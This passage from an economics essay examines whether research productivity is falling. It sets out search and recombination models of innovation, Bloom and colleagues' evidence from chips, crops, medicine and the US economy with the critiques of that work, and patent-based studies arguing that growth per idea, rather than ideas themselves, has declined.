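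The model fits the data imperfectly. Kortum reported that econometric estimates of 1/α were generally below 0.1, which means a fairly thin tail. When he set the model to match such estimates, industrial research accounted for only 10–20% of productivity growth. He also left out any effect of one discovery on the quality of later draws, for simplicity and not because he thought such effects unimportant.

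### When ideas combine

Drawing from a fixed pool may be the wrong model if inventors build new ideas out of old ones, because the number of possible ideas then grows extremely fast. Jones (2004) points out in *Growth and Ideas* that a process with twenty steps can be ordered in so many ways that someone trying one order every second since the universe began would have covered less than a fifth of them. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked how many such combinations are, like chicken ice cream, not worth making.

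In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compared research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to breed new ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the idea with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, researchers gain 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which yield about 61 more ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for a few rounds, then becomes much faster than exponential.

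Weitzman's explanation for why this hasn't happened is that testing costs money. In the essay's example, each test costs $1 million, so the entire American GDP of 2020 would pay for 21 million tests. That is more than enough to test the 1.6 million possible pairs in the fifth round, but not the 153 million in the sixth. From then on, progress depends on the research budget. New ideas raise income, some of which pays for more tests, and the economy can grow at a steady exponential rate.

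This result relies on an assumption about cost, which *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) makes explicit. In its version of the model, the chance that a combination works depends on how much researchers spend on it, and the expected cost of a useful idea falls towards a constant as combinations become more plentiful. Someone who believes that discoveries get more expensive would reject this assumption. Weitzman also considered the possibility that combining ideas gets harder, and found that growth can then stop. Tsur and Zemel found that even with constant costs, an economy with too little capital, or too low a return on it, eventually stagnates.

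Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* starts from a thin tail instead, so good combinations do become harder to find. Suppose that each ingredient is either in or out of a recipe. N ingredients then give 2^N recipes. If the quality of each recipe comes from an exponential distribution, the best one has a typical quality of

ln(2^N) = N × ln 2 ≈ 0.69N

Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes, the best of which has a quality of about 6.9. Twenty give just over a million, the best of which has a quality of about 13.9. Doubling the ingredients doubles the best quality because the number of recipes grows fast enough to offset the thin tail of the quality distribution. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe.

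The result holds for several common distributions, though not for all thin tails. With the normal distribution, quality grows at half the rate of the number of ingredients. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model lifespans, the tail is so thin that even this many recipes add only a constant amount of quality per year. If a distribution has a maximum, more recipes cannot raise quality above it. With a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, for example, going from ten ingredients to twenty raises the quality of the best recipe from about 0.999 to 0.999999.

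Jones assumes that researchers pay to add an ingredient and then learn the quality of every recipe that contains it. This assumption is generous because the eleventh ingredient adds 1,024 new recipes and the twenty-first adds more than a million. If each test cost one dollar, testing every recipe from 40 ingredients would cost about $1.1 trillion, and from 50 ingredients about a thousand times as much. Research budgets have never grown that fast. If researchers had to pay for every test, the number of draws from the thin-tailed distribution would again grow only exponentially, and economic growth would slow.

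Jones replies that researchers can rule out bad combinations without testing them, just as people can dismiss chicken ice cream without making it. Chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining every line, and the mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never entered his mind. In the simplest version of the model, the number of record-breaking ideas per researcher stays constant, so researchers only need time for the promising ones. Judging ideas without testing them is plausible for experts in a field they understand well, but less plausible where the only way to learn whether something works is to build it.

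There may also be a limit to how well anyone can sort ideas in advance. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl modelled researchers whose ability to search weakens as the possibilities multiply, and found that progress slows but never stops. They doubt that AI could remove the problem permanently, because 266 ideas have about as many combinations as the observable universe has atoms. But a searcher need not examine every combination if good ones resemble each other. Jones treats recipes as independent even when they share nearly all their ingredients, and leaves the effects of this resemblance to future work.

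### Rising effort and steady growth

Economists often skip the individual draws and write a single equation for the technology as a whole. The usual one comes from Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, which argued that earlier models were wrong to predict faster growth whenever there were more researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write it as

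change in A = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and its change is how much it rises in a year. L is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research goes when more people do it at once. If λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the yearly gain. If λ = 0.5, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work, doubling the effort raises the yearly gain by only 41%.

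The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly percentage improvements get harder as technology advances. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones describes two opposing effects: earlier discoveries can help later researchers, or they can leave less to find. When β is below 1, the first effect is stronger, and a given team makes larger absolute gains as technology improves. When β is above 1, the gains shrink, and at exactly 1 they stay the same, as with the corn yields that rose by a constant number of bushels a year.

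Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of technology. Steady growth therefore requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

With λ = 1 and β = 2, research effort must grow by 4% a year, doubling roughly every 18 years, for technology to improve by 2% a year. If effort stops growing, technology still improves, but each doubling of its level cuts the growth rate to a quarter. Under constant effort, growth slows whenever β is positive, stays exponential if β is zero, and speeds up if β is negative.

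Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* gives a version without equations. Each step up a ladder of technology takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the last, and the number of inventors doubles every century, so civilisation climbs one step per century. If the number of inventors doubled every 50 years, civilisation would climb two steps per century. If the number stopped growing, each step would take twice as long as the one before. AI systems that do research could make research effort grow along with technology, which may or may not outpace the rising difficulty.

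Kortum's model leads to the same equation. The best of N draws from a Pareto tail grows as N^(1/α), so raising A by 1% takes α% more accumulated draws. The yearly gain then follows the equation with λ = 1, β = α and a constant multiplier. The exponent α therefore measures both how thin the tail is and how fast research gets harder.

### What the models need from data

In these models, finding a new best result gets harder as the search continues, even with good institutions and hard-working scientists. We should therefore expect research productivity to fall even in a healthy field. Economists have measured such declines in many fields.

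We can't determine which model is right from steady growth in the past. Kortum derives such growth from a Pareto tail and exponentially growing draws, and Jones derives it from an exponential tail and draws that increase far faster. Jones also shows that even a constant number of draws per year can produce exponential growth if the tail is thick enough, though he considers this unrealistic because it would make firms much more unequal than they are. These models fit the same growth curve but predict different outcomes when research effort levels off.

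Patent counts can help to distinguish Kortum's model from Jones's. In Kortum's model the number of record-breaking ideas per year is constant, while in Jones's it rises exponentially because each record is a small improvement. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. In 2019 they received 186,000. Jones argues that, under Kortum's model, the increase in all US patents would imply an eightfold rise in economic growth, which did not occur. This favours the view that record-breaking ideas are small rather than large improvements, though Jones acknowledges that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent.

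Researchers can estimate β from past effort and results without knowing the tail, but they need the tail to know whether β will stay the same. It is constant if the tail is Pareto. If the tail is exponential and each test takes the same effort, β equals the quality of the best find plus one, so it rises from about 8 to about 15 as quality doubles from 7 to 14. A forecast made at quality 7 that assumed a constant β would have matched the data up to that point but overestimated later progress.

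## Research effort and results in chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

In many models of economic growth, a constant number of researchers can improve a technology by the same percentage every year, but in the search models from the last section, growth slows unless research effort keeps rising. In a study first released in late 2016 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in computer chips, four crops, medicine, American firms and the whole American economy, and found that research productivity fell in almost every case.

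### Measuring effort

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages instead of just correcting it for inflation, because wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy. If a laboratory always employs 1,000 scientists while wages quadruple and prices double over several decades, its spending doubles after correcting for inflation, so its research seems to have doubled. Dividing by wages gives 1,000 scientists in both periods.

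This method also gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, doubt that pay follows ability so closely. When Steve Wozniak co-founded Apple in 1976, he was earning about $25,000 a year at Hewlett-Packard, only 1.2 times the average for a male graduate.

Bloom and colleagues also assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If researchers duplicated so much of each other's work that effective effort grew only with the square root of actual effort (λ = 0.5), an 18-fold rise in effort would count as only a 4.2-fold rise. Research productivity would still fall, but more slowly.

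### Chips and Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is 35% growth a year with continuous compounding (ln 2 divided by 2), or 41% from one year to the next. Bloom and colleagues treated this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide. They included once-famous firms such as Fairchild because leaving them out would have understated early research and exaggerated the later rise.

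Effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold. The natural logarithm of 18 is about 2.89, so over 43 years the yearly fall is

2.89 / 43 ≈ 0.067

or about 7%. At that rate, research productivity halves every ten years. If researchers had remained as productive as they were in 1971, the workforce of 2014 would have doubled the number of transistors every six weeks.

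The factor of 18 depends on whose spending counts. It drops to 8 if each firm's research is weighted by the fraction of its patents that are in semiconductors. At Intel, that fraction fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. For Intel alone the factor is 347, but this mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

A fall of 7% a year might suggest that chips are a nearly exhausted field. But research productivity also falls faster when a technology advances faster, and chips advanced extremely fast. Dividing the yearly fall by the yearly growth gives the exponent β from the last section:

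β = 7 / 35 = 0.2

With this value, each doubling of the number of transistors makes the next doubling only about 15% harder, but these increases compounded over more than 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4, so each doubling of productivity makes further growth about ten times as hard. Chips therefore show the mildest diminishing returns of any case with a steady decline. Firms accepted the rising cost because demand for better chips grew quickly.

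These values of β are approximate because they come from dividing one growth rate by another. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) consider this method suitable for back-of-the-envelope calculations. Estimating λ and β separately requires data on the level of the technology on at least four dates, and more if the data are noisy.

Even a rough value of β shows how much the growing research workforce mattered. If β was 0.2 and research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the number of transistors on a chip would have doubled about ten times by 2014, a thousandfold increase, compared with the roughly three-millionfold increase that Moore's law implies. A single agent with a fixed research staff would have made large gains in chips but fallen far behind the industry.

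### Crops, medicine and firms

The table shows the results for chips and for the main other cases.

| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Soybeans, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 19-fold |
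| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6.1-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | fell 3.8-fold |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold |
| All cancers, by publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold |
| All cancers, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | fell 4.8-fold |
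| Heart disease, by publications | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | fell 5.3-fold |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |

For crops, Bloom and colleagues measured the percentage growth in yield per planted acre over five-year periods, after smoothing out the effects of weather. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The narrower measure of research effort covers breeding and genetic modification, while the broader one adds research on herbicides and pesticides. Research productivity fell most steeply for corn, because effort rose 23-fold while percentage growth in yields more than halved. Cotton is an exception to this decline only on the broader measure.

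In medicine, they measured years of life saved by multiplying the share of deaths that a disease causes, the years of life lost per death, and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. If a cancer causes 25% of deaths, each person who dies of it loses 12 years of life, and better treatment cuts the cancer's death rate by 1%, the gain is 0.25 × 12 × 0.01 = 0.03 years per person, or 30 years per 1,000 people.

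Spending on each disease is hard to separate, so they measured effort by the number of scientific publications or published clinical trials. These counts are a much weaker measure than spending, because a short report counts as much as a trial with thousands of patients. The results also depend heavily on which count is used. For cancer, research productivity barely fell per publication but fell almost fivefold per trial. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards. By 2006, each published cancer trial was associated with just over one year of life saved per 100,000 people, down from more than eight in 1985.

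The number of new drugs approved per unit of research effort also partly recovered. By 2007 it had fallen to one-eleventh of its 1970 level, but by 2014 it was back up to one-fifth.

To check whether these cases were typical, Bloom and colleagues studied publicly traded American firms, using growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas. Across their samples, research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average, so after thirty years it took about 15 times as much research to maintain the same growth rate. Firms varied widely, and research productivity rose in 22% of the 1,712 firms whose sales they followed for two decades.

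The firm data are broader than the case studies but less convincing. A firm can increase its sales by advertising or by buying a competitor, and young firms often grow quickly before slowing for reasons unrelated to research. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a firm shrank, but this made little difference. When they kept such firms and counted any growth below 1% as 1%, research productivity fell by 10.3% a year instead of 11.1% in their three-decade sample.

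### The whole economy

Research could become less productive in every existing industry without becoming less productive overall, if people kept inventing new industries. To test this, Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of total factor productivity with all American investment in "intellectual property products", a category that is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films.

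US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth fell by nearly half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or a little over 5% a year. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Effort doubled only about every 16 years over this period, which is consistent with the slowdown in growth.

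The measure of effort leaves out foreign research, although Americans also benefit from discoveries made abroad. Bloom and colleagues argue that including it would not change their main result, because research effort also grew enormously in the rest of the world.

### Percentages or absolute amounts

The most common criticism of the study is that it measures progress in percentages. The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, counted 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, an increase of more than 30 million times. He thought no one should be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes more researchers than going from one to two.

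The result reverses if we count the added transistors instead. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the number of transistors on a chip was rising more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Research effort rose only 18-fold, so each researcher was adding about 64,000 times as many transistors as in 1971.

Scott Alexander's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) reports an answer to this objection. At a conference, many people asked Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, why the study compared a percentage with an absolute number of researchers. Webb replied that a discovery naturally improves a chip by a percentage. If a new material makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension, about 5% more of them fit on the chip, whether it held a hundred or a million before.

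Webb's answer is persuasive for chips, partly because their progress can be measured in more than one absolute unit. If a million times as many transistors fit into the same area, each is a thousandth as wide. Shrinking a transistor's width by a given percentage then removes a thousandth as many nanometres. Measured in nanometres, research productivity fell about 18,000-fold, even though the number of transistors added per researcher rose 64,000-fold.

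For crops, it is less clear that a better seed should raise yields by a percentage rather than by a number of bushels. The choice matters much less when a technology improves slowly, because we convert a fall in research productivity from percentages to absolute amounts by dividing it by the factor by which the technology improved. Corn yields nearly doubled between 1969 and 2009, so the 52-fold fall becomes about 27-fold, and the 12-fold fall on the broader measure becomes about sixfold. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year and so nearly tripled in seventy years, which reduces the 41-fold fall for the whole economy to about 14-fold. Using absolute amounts reverses the result for chips but still leaves a large decline in research productivity for corn and the whole economy.

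Guzey and colleagues also say that Bloom and colleagues used units inconsistently. Life expectancy and crop yields both rose by roughly constant amounts, yet Bloom and colleagues measured the first in years and the second in percentages. If researchers choose units in which progress looks steady, any rise in effort appears as a fall in research productivity. This criticism fits the chip case well, since Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate. It fits the disease cases less well, because the results varied. Years of life saved from cancer peaked around 1990 at more than 100 per 1,000 people and fell to about 60 in the 2000s.

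The choice can also turn a fall in research productivity into a rise in medicine. Guzey and colleagues suggest that each extra year of life should take more ideas than the last, because the risk of death rises steeply with age. If life expectancy grows as the logarithm of the number of ideas, medical researchers became 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006. But if each extra year takes more ideas, researchers still have to do more work to add it, and patients still wait longer.

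In their reply to Guzey and colleagues, Bloom and his co-authors argue that if exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress, exponential growth is certainly getting harder to achieve. This argument answers the question they set out to test, but it does not show that individual discoveries are harder to make.

Alexander accepts the data but thinks we should have expected constant growth from rapidly rising effort. If economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, the 2% growth rate of 1930 would now be about 50%. He illustrates the rising difficulty of discovery with the chemical elements. In the seventeenth century, one man discovered phosphorus by studying his own urine. To make element 117, an international team had to ship rare berkelium from Tennessee to Russia and bombard it with a special form of calcium. The resulting atoms lasted a few milliseconds.

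His argument weakens the suggestion that something must have gone wrong with science in recent decades. Worse institutions could still be part of the cause, because a field could be getting harder and also be managed worse.

### Which research counts

Guzey and colleagues try to show that the chip result is fragile by changing the estimate of effort in four steps. They begin with the study's own narrower estimate, an 8-fold rise. They halve it to 4-fold by supposing that half of semiconductor research now serves other products, such as solar cells and sensors. They then remove the rest of the rise by supposing that the typical researcher has become less able. Finally, they suppose that ageing, bureaucratic firms make it twice as hard to produce ideas and put them to use, which turns the fall in research productivity into a twofold rise.

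Only the first of the four steps uses measured spending. The last does not belong in the calculation, because if bureaucracy makes research less productive, then research productivity has fallen and bureaucracy is part of the reason. The other three steps are just enough to cancel the decline. Guzey and colleagues themselves find it implausible that the research needed to double the number of transistors stayed constant. But their second step points to a real problem. If a firm's research increasingly helps other products, comparing its whole cost with progress in one product exaggerates the decline.

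Discoveries outside an industry can also help it, as when materials scientists find something that improves chips. Such help makes chip researchers look more productive than they are, so it hides some of the decline in their productivity, unless the help was greater in the 1970s than later. Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence that it was.

For corn, the measured fall in research productivity depends on which research is counted. The example in the first section counted all agricultural research and showed no fall in bushels gained per unit of effort. The study of 1969–2009 counted only research on corn and found a large fall, even when gains were measured in bushels. Money may have moved to corn from other agricultural research, including work that had helped corn indirectly. If so, the effort behind higher yields rose less than research on corn alone did.

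The effort measures in medicine have a more basic flaw. In *Counting Clinical Trials*, Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024) used language models to identify about 150,000 publications from 2010 to 2022 that reported the results of a drug trial, and found that the number of trials had stayed stable. Keyword searches like the one in the Bloom study show a sharp increase over the same period because they also pick up reviews and other articles that only discuss trials, and such articles have become more common.

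This recount starts in 2010, after the cancer figures end and just before the heart disease figures end, so we cannot use it to estimate the error in earlier decades. It is still a reason to distrust the steep declines per trial, especially as the declines per publication are much smaller. Publication counts are also flawed, because the mix of articles and of countries producing them has changed.

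The delay between research and its results, which Alston and Pardey stressed, cannot easily explain a decline that lasts for decades. If effort rises by 7% a year and takes ten years to have an effect, today's results depend on the effort of ten years ago, which was also rising by 7% a year. Delays matter more when research spending has recently jumped or the usual delay has changed.

### Later tests

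Results from other countries could show whether the decline is peculiar to the United States, which grew unusually fast after the Second World War and might have returned to normal. Böing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the firm-level analysis with three decades of data from Germany and China, the biggest spenders on research in Europe and Asia according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*. They found declining research productivity in both countries. Their study is the only replication of that analysis listed in FORRT's online atlas of replication studies.

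That makes an explanation based only on American institutions less likely. The weaknesses of the firm data remain, because Böing and Hünermund used the same method. Chinese and German firms have also grown under very different conditions, so their similar declines may have different causes.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on American manufacturing, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the productivity a firm gains from doing more research grew sharply from 1976 to 2018. It also presents evidence that innovations now become obsolete sooner because competitors overtake them.

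Both results can be true. Suppose a firm's research project used to cut its costs by 1% for ten years and now cuts them by 2% for three years. Because the benefit ends sooner, the firm needs new projects more often to stay ahead. Research effort could then rise without faster growth, even though ideas were no harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, likewise found that patents per unit of research had risen. These studies don't dispute that growth per unit of research effort has fallen, but they challenge the inference that discovery has become harder.

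### Effort that moves to new products

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from the performance of products that researchers are already improving. This can miss important progress that comes from replacing those products with new ones. Guzey and colleagues imagine economists of an earlier era studying mechanical gears, relays or vacuum tubes. Those economists might have found that improvements were becoming more expensive, but they could not have known that transistors would make those technologies obsolete. If researchers leave an old product for a more promising one, the old product's results don't include their best new work.

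Figures for the whole economy may miss this shift even though they include new products, because they depend on total factor productivity, which measures new products poorly. Guzey and colleagues note that American total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982. But technology did not go backwards in those years. Intel went from 3,500 transistors on a chip to 134,000, average crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Free products add to the problem. Sales of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* counted towards economic output, while Wikipedia, which has many more articles and readers, adds almost nothing to it.

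These errors would have to grow over time to explain the falling trend. Missing the same proportion of progress in every decade would leave the 41-fold fall unchanged. To remove it entirely, the ratio of true to measured growth would have to be about 41 times as high in the 2000s as in the 1930s, which is hard to believe even for a decade when most people got the internet. Mismeasurement could explain part of the decline, but not plausibly most of it.

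Bloom and colleagues admit one remaining loophole in their argument. All the extra research might have gone into improving existing products, while the research that creates new ones stayed constant in size and productivity. They think this is unlikely, because a growing population should also have supplied more people to invent new products. But they do not measure how research divides between the two kinds of work, so they cannot rule it out.

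## Patents per research dollar and the case that markets changed

Growth per unit of research can fall because researchers have fewer ideas or because each idea adds less to growth. Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth, so they cannot tell which has happened. The two possibilities are the two terms on the right of this identity:

growth per unit of research = ideas per unit of research × growth per idea

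Fort and colleagues measured the terms separately, using patents to stand for ideas. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of almost every private American firm with employees from 1977 to 2021. They counted only patents that firms applied for by 2016, because the patent office can take years to decide. Over this period, research spending rose 2.9-fold after inflation, while sales per worker kept growing at roughly the same rate. Growth per research dollar therefore fell by about two-thirds.

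### More patents from each research dollar

Patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their 1977–81 level. For both trends to hold, growth per patent must have fallen to about

(1 / 2.9) / 1.5 ≈ 0.23

of its earlier level. This is a rough figure, partly because the patent ratio covers only firms in government surveys of research spending. Still, if patents are a fair measure of ideas, firms had plenty of them, and the whole decline came from growth per idea.

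Fort and colleagues adjust spending for consumer prices instead of dividing it by wages. This does not explain why their result differs from Bloom and colleagues', because dividing by wages would have made research effort grow less and patents per unit of effort rise more.

The choice of firms affects the result more. Among publicly listed companies, patents per research dollar ended below their starting level, much like the declines that led Kortum and others to build their models. But listed companies' share of American patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from 78% in the late 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, so studies of either group miss much of the newer invention. Part of the rise in the wider sample may come from a change in which firms answered the surveys, which until 1992 covered only manufacturers already known to do research.

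Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) reached a similar conclusion using patent applications from 1968 to 2019. They found that the productivity of research workers rose by about 1% a year, and they blame the slowdown in innovation on a shortage of research capital, such as laboratory equipment, rather than a shortage of ideas.

Fort and colleagues also estimated an elasticity, the percentage increase in a firm's patents that accompanies a 1% increase in its accumulated research. The 2026 text gives 0.26 for 1977–81 and 0.48 for 2012–16, as does their April 2025 draft, but the 2026 appendix lists 0.27 and 0.51. Using the appendix figures, doubling a firm's accumulated research was associated with about 20% more patents in the first period and 42% more in the last.

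The elasticity can rise even as the same amount of research produces fewer patents. Suppose a firm with R units of research used to get 10 × R^0.25 patents and now gets R^0.5. The elasticity has doubled. A firm with 10,000 units gets 100 patents in both periods, but a firm with 100 units now gets 10 instead of 32. We therefore also need to know how the multiplier changed. In this example, it fell from 10 to 1.

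Fort and colleagues found a clear fall in the multiplier in only two of 18 versions of their analysis, but one of those two used research spending, the most direct measure of effort. They accept that this somewhat supports the view that patents are getting harder to obtain. I put little weight on either the rising elasticity or the falling multiplier, because a steeper curve often comes with a lower starting point. The simple ratio of patents to dollars is easier to interpret.

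### Finding breakthroughs in the text of patents

More patents would mean little if most were trivial. To identify the important ones, *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) searched more than nine million American patents for those whose wording was unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones.

Kelly and colleagues first gave each term in a patent a weight, which is high if the patent uses the term often and earlier patents rarely did. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". Tens of thousands of later patents used it, so a standard method would treat it as common and give it little weight. Kelly and colleagues avoided this by counting only patents granted before Tesla's.

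They then scored the similarity of each pair of patents from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions), and calculated

importance = total similarity to later patents / total similarity to earlier patents

Tesla's patent scores highly because it was unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system was also similar to later patents, but it scores lower because it was similar to earlier ones too. The final score subtracts the average for the patent's year, because changes in language affect all patents. Patents in the top 10% count as breakthroughs, though Fort and colleagues use a stricter cut-off of 5%.

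Kelly and colleagues tested their method on about 250 historically significant patents. It ranked them at the 74th percentile on average, compared with the 54th for citations, but the gap nearly vanished once they removed yearly averages from both measures. The method also made some bad mistakes, placing pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. Newer tools might do better, since *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) found that modern language models match human judgements of patent similarity much more closely than traditional word-frequency methods.

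If every patent became less original by the same amount, subtracting the yearly average would remove the decline. The measure can therefore show whether unusually important patents became more common, but not whether the typical patent became less original.

Fort and colleagues found that breakthroughs per research dollar surged around 1990, during the boom in personal computers and the internet, and then fell sharply. When the data ended in 2011, the ratio was above its starting level and the number of breakthroughs had begun to rise again. Asterisk puts the ratio's increase since 1977 at threefold, but that figure does not appear in the text of either version of the study. The surge and fall suggest that a new field opened and its best ideas then became scarcer, which fits the declines Bloom and colleagues found within particular technologies.

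### From patents to growth

Fort and colleagues next examined whether firms whose patent holdings grew faster also increased their sales per worker faster. In 1977–82, patent growth that was 10 percentage points higher went with sales-per-worker growth that was 1.2 points higher. That figure rose to 4.7 points in 1982–87 and was 3.7 points in 2012–17, so the link between patents and growth held up but did not strengthen steadily. The 2025 draft had tested this only for listed companies and found no clear trend.

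The growth that firms had in common, after accounting for their patents, size and age, rose until the early 1990s and then fell. From 1977 to 2017, patenting firms' five-year sales growth rates add up to 70 percentage points. Patents predict 19 of those points, or 27%, and changes in employment predict another 26. Fort and colleagues conclude that firms' own research still works and that something outside it has reduced growth.

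### How markets could waste good inventions

Asterisk argues that changes in markets explain the missing growth. A country's productivity is an average of its firms' productivity, weighted by their size, so it rises when firms improve and also when more productive firms take market share from less productive ones.

Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers. One produces 100 units per worker and the other 50, for an average of 75. The more productive firm then invents something that raises its output to 120 per worker. If it expands to 70% of the workforce, the industry's average rises by 32%. If it stays at half, the average rises by 13%, and if it shrinks to 40%, by only 4%. The same invention can therefore add eight times as much growth in one market as in another.

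According to Asterisk, Decker and colleagues found that this kind of expansion had weakened in the United States. The average firm's productivity grew as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. Akcigit and Ates studied the decline in business dynamism, which includes the entry of new firms and competition between existing ones. They compared possible causes, such as corporate taxes, research subsidies and the cost of entering a market, and attributed almost all of the decline to lagging firms catching up with leaders more slowly.

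Asterisk combines these findings into a story in which less productive firms stay on top while more productive ones cannot catch up. But in the work by Akcigit and Ates, the less productive firms are the ones that fail to catch up. The first problem is that customers and workers do not move to better firms, and the second is that good techniques do not spread to worse ones. Either would reduce growth per idea, but they need different remedies.

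Fort and colleagues' results give mixed support to the claim that better firms stopped expanding. Patenting firms' sales grew faster than other firms' sales from 1987 to 2002, but this advantage then disappeared, and by the 2010s patenting firms were growing more slowly than the others. Firms that added more patents, however, still grew faster than those that added fewer. The comparison also counts only sales by American establishments, although many inventive firms had moved their manufacturing abroad.

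Slower spread of techniques fits the evidence better, because it would reduce growth across many firms without weakening the link between a firm's own patents and its sales. Fort and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they did not measure how ideas spread between firms. Other causes could produce the same pattern. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, where Fort's co-author Nathan Goldschlag works, also lists the political influence of large firms and slower growth of the labour force, which reduced the number of start-ups.

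The Economic Innovation Group warns that even millions of AI researchers might not produce an economy-wide boom if their ideas failed to spread. A single firm can use its own inventions without competitors adopting them, so it could keep advancing despite slow diffusion, though harder discovery would slow it directly.

The market explanation also covers only part of the decline, since it concerns roughly the period after 1980, and Bloom and colleagues measured falling research productivity from the 1930s onwards. It does not explain why sustaining Moore's law takes increasing research effort, because the number of transistors on a chip does not depend on which firm has the largest market share.

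### Whether a patent is worth what it used to be

The case for plentiful ideas assumes that a patent represents roughly the same amount of invention in each decade. Law and business strategy both make this doubtful. In 1982, Congress created a single appeals court for patent cases, which upheld patents more often than earlier courts had. Firms also build up patents to block competitors or bargain with them. Fort and colleagues allow for changes that affect all firms equally, but not for those that affect big research spenders most. If large firms began to patent more of their minor results, the estimated elasticity could rise without anyone having better ideas. Patent counts also leave out trade secrets, which creates the opposite error.

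Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had come to represent less innovation, their link with growth should have weakened. This is a reasonable check, but a patent can help a firm take customers from a rival without raising total output. Kogan and colleagues, whose work the 2025 draft discusses, found that a firm's productivity falls when its competitors receive more valuable patents. The link between a firm's patents and its growth could therefore stay strong while the economy gained less from each patent. The faster obsolescence reported in *The Rising Returns to R&D* fits this account.

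Kogan and colleagues estimated each patent's value from how the firm's share price moved when the patent office granted it. Using these estimates, the 2025 draft found that the elasticity of patent value to research spending fell from 0.28 to about zero, so by the end firms that increased their research gained almost no extra patent value. Asterisk describes this as a fall in the value of the average patent, which an elasticity does not measure. The draft also found that patent value rose over time after accounting for research. The 2026 version omits this analysis.

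Share prices measure what a patent is worth to its owner, which may have little to do with how inventive it is. Kelly and colleagues ranked patents by importance and compared those of the same type that the same firm received in the same year. The estimated market value of a patent at the 90th percentile of the ranking was less than 0.5% higher than that of a patent at the median.

Even if patents reflected real inventions and the standards for granting them stayed the same, researchers could produce more patents that each add less to growth, as in Jones's recipe model. Patents per research dollar could therefore hold steady or rise while research got harder in Bloom and colleagues' sense. Fort and colleagues point out that the total stock of patents has also grown faster in percentage terms, but this answers the objection only if new patents are as valuable as old ones.

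### How to tell fewer ideas from less growth per idea

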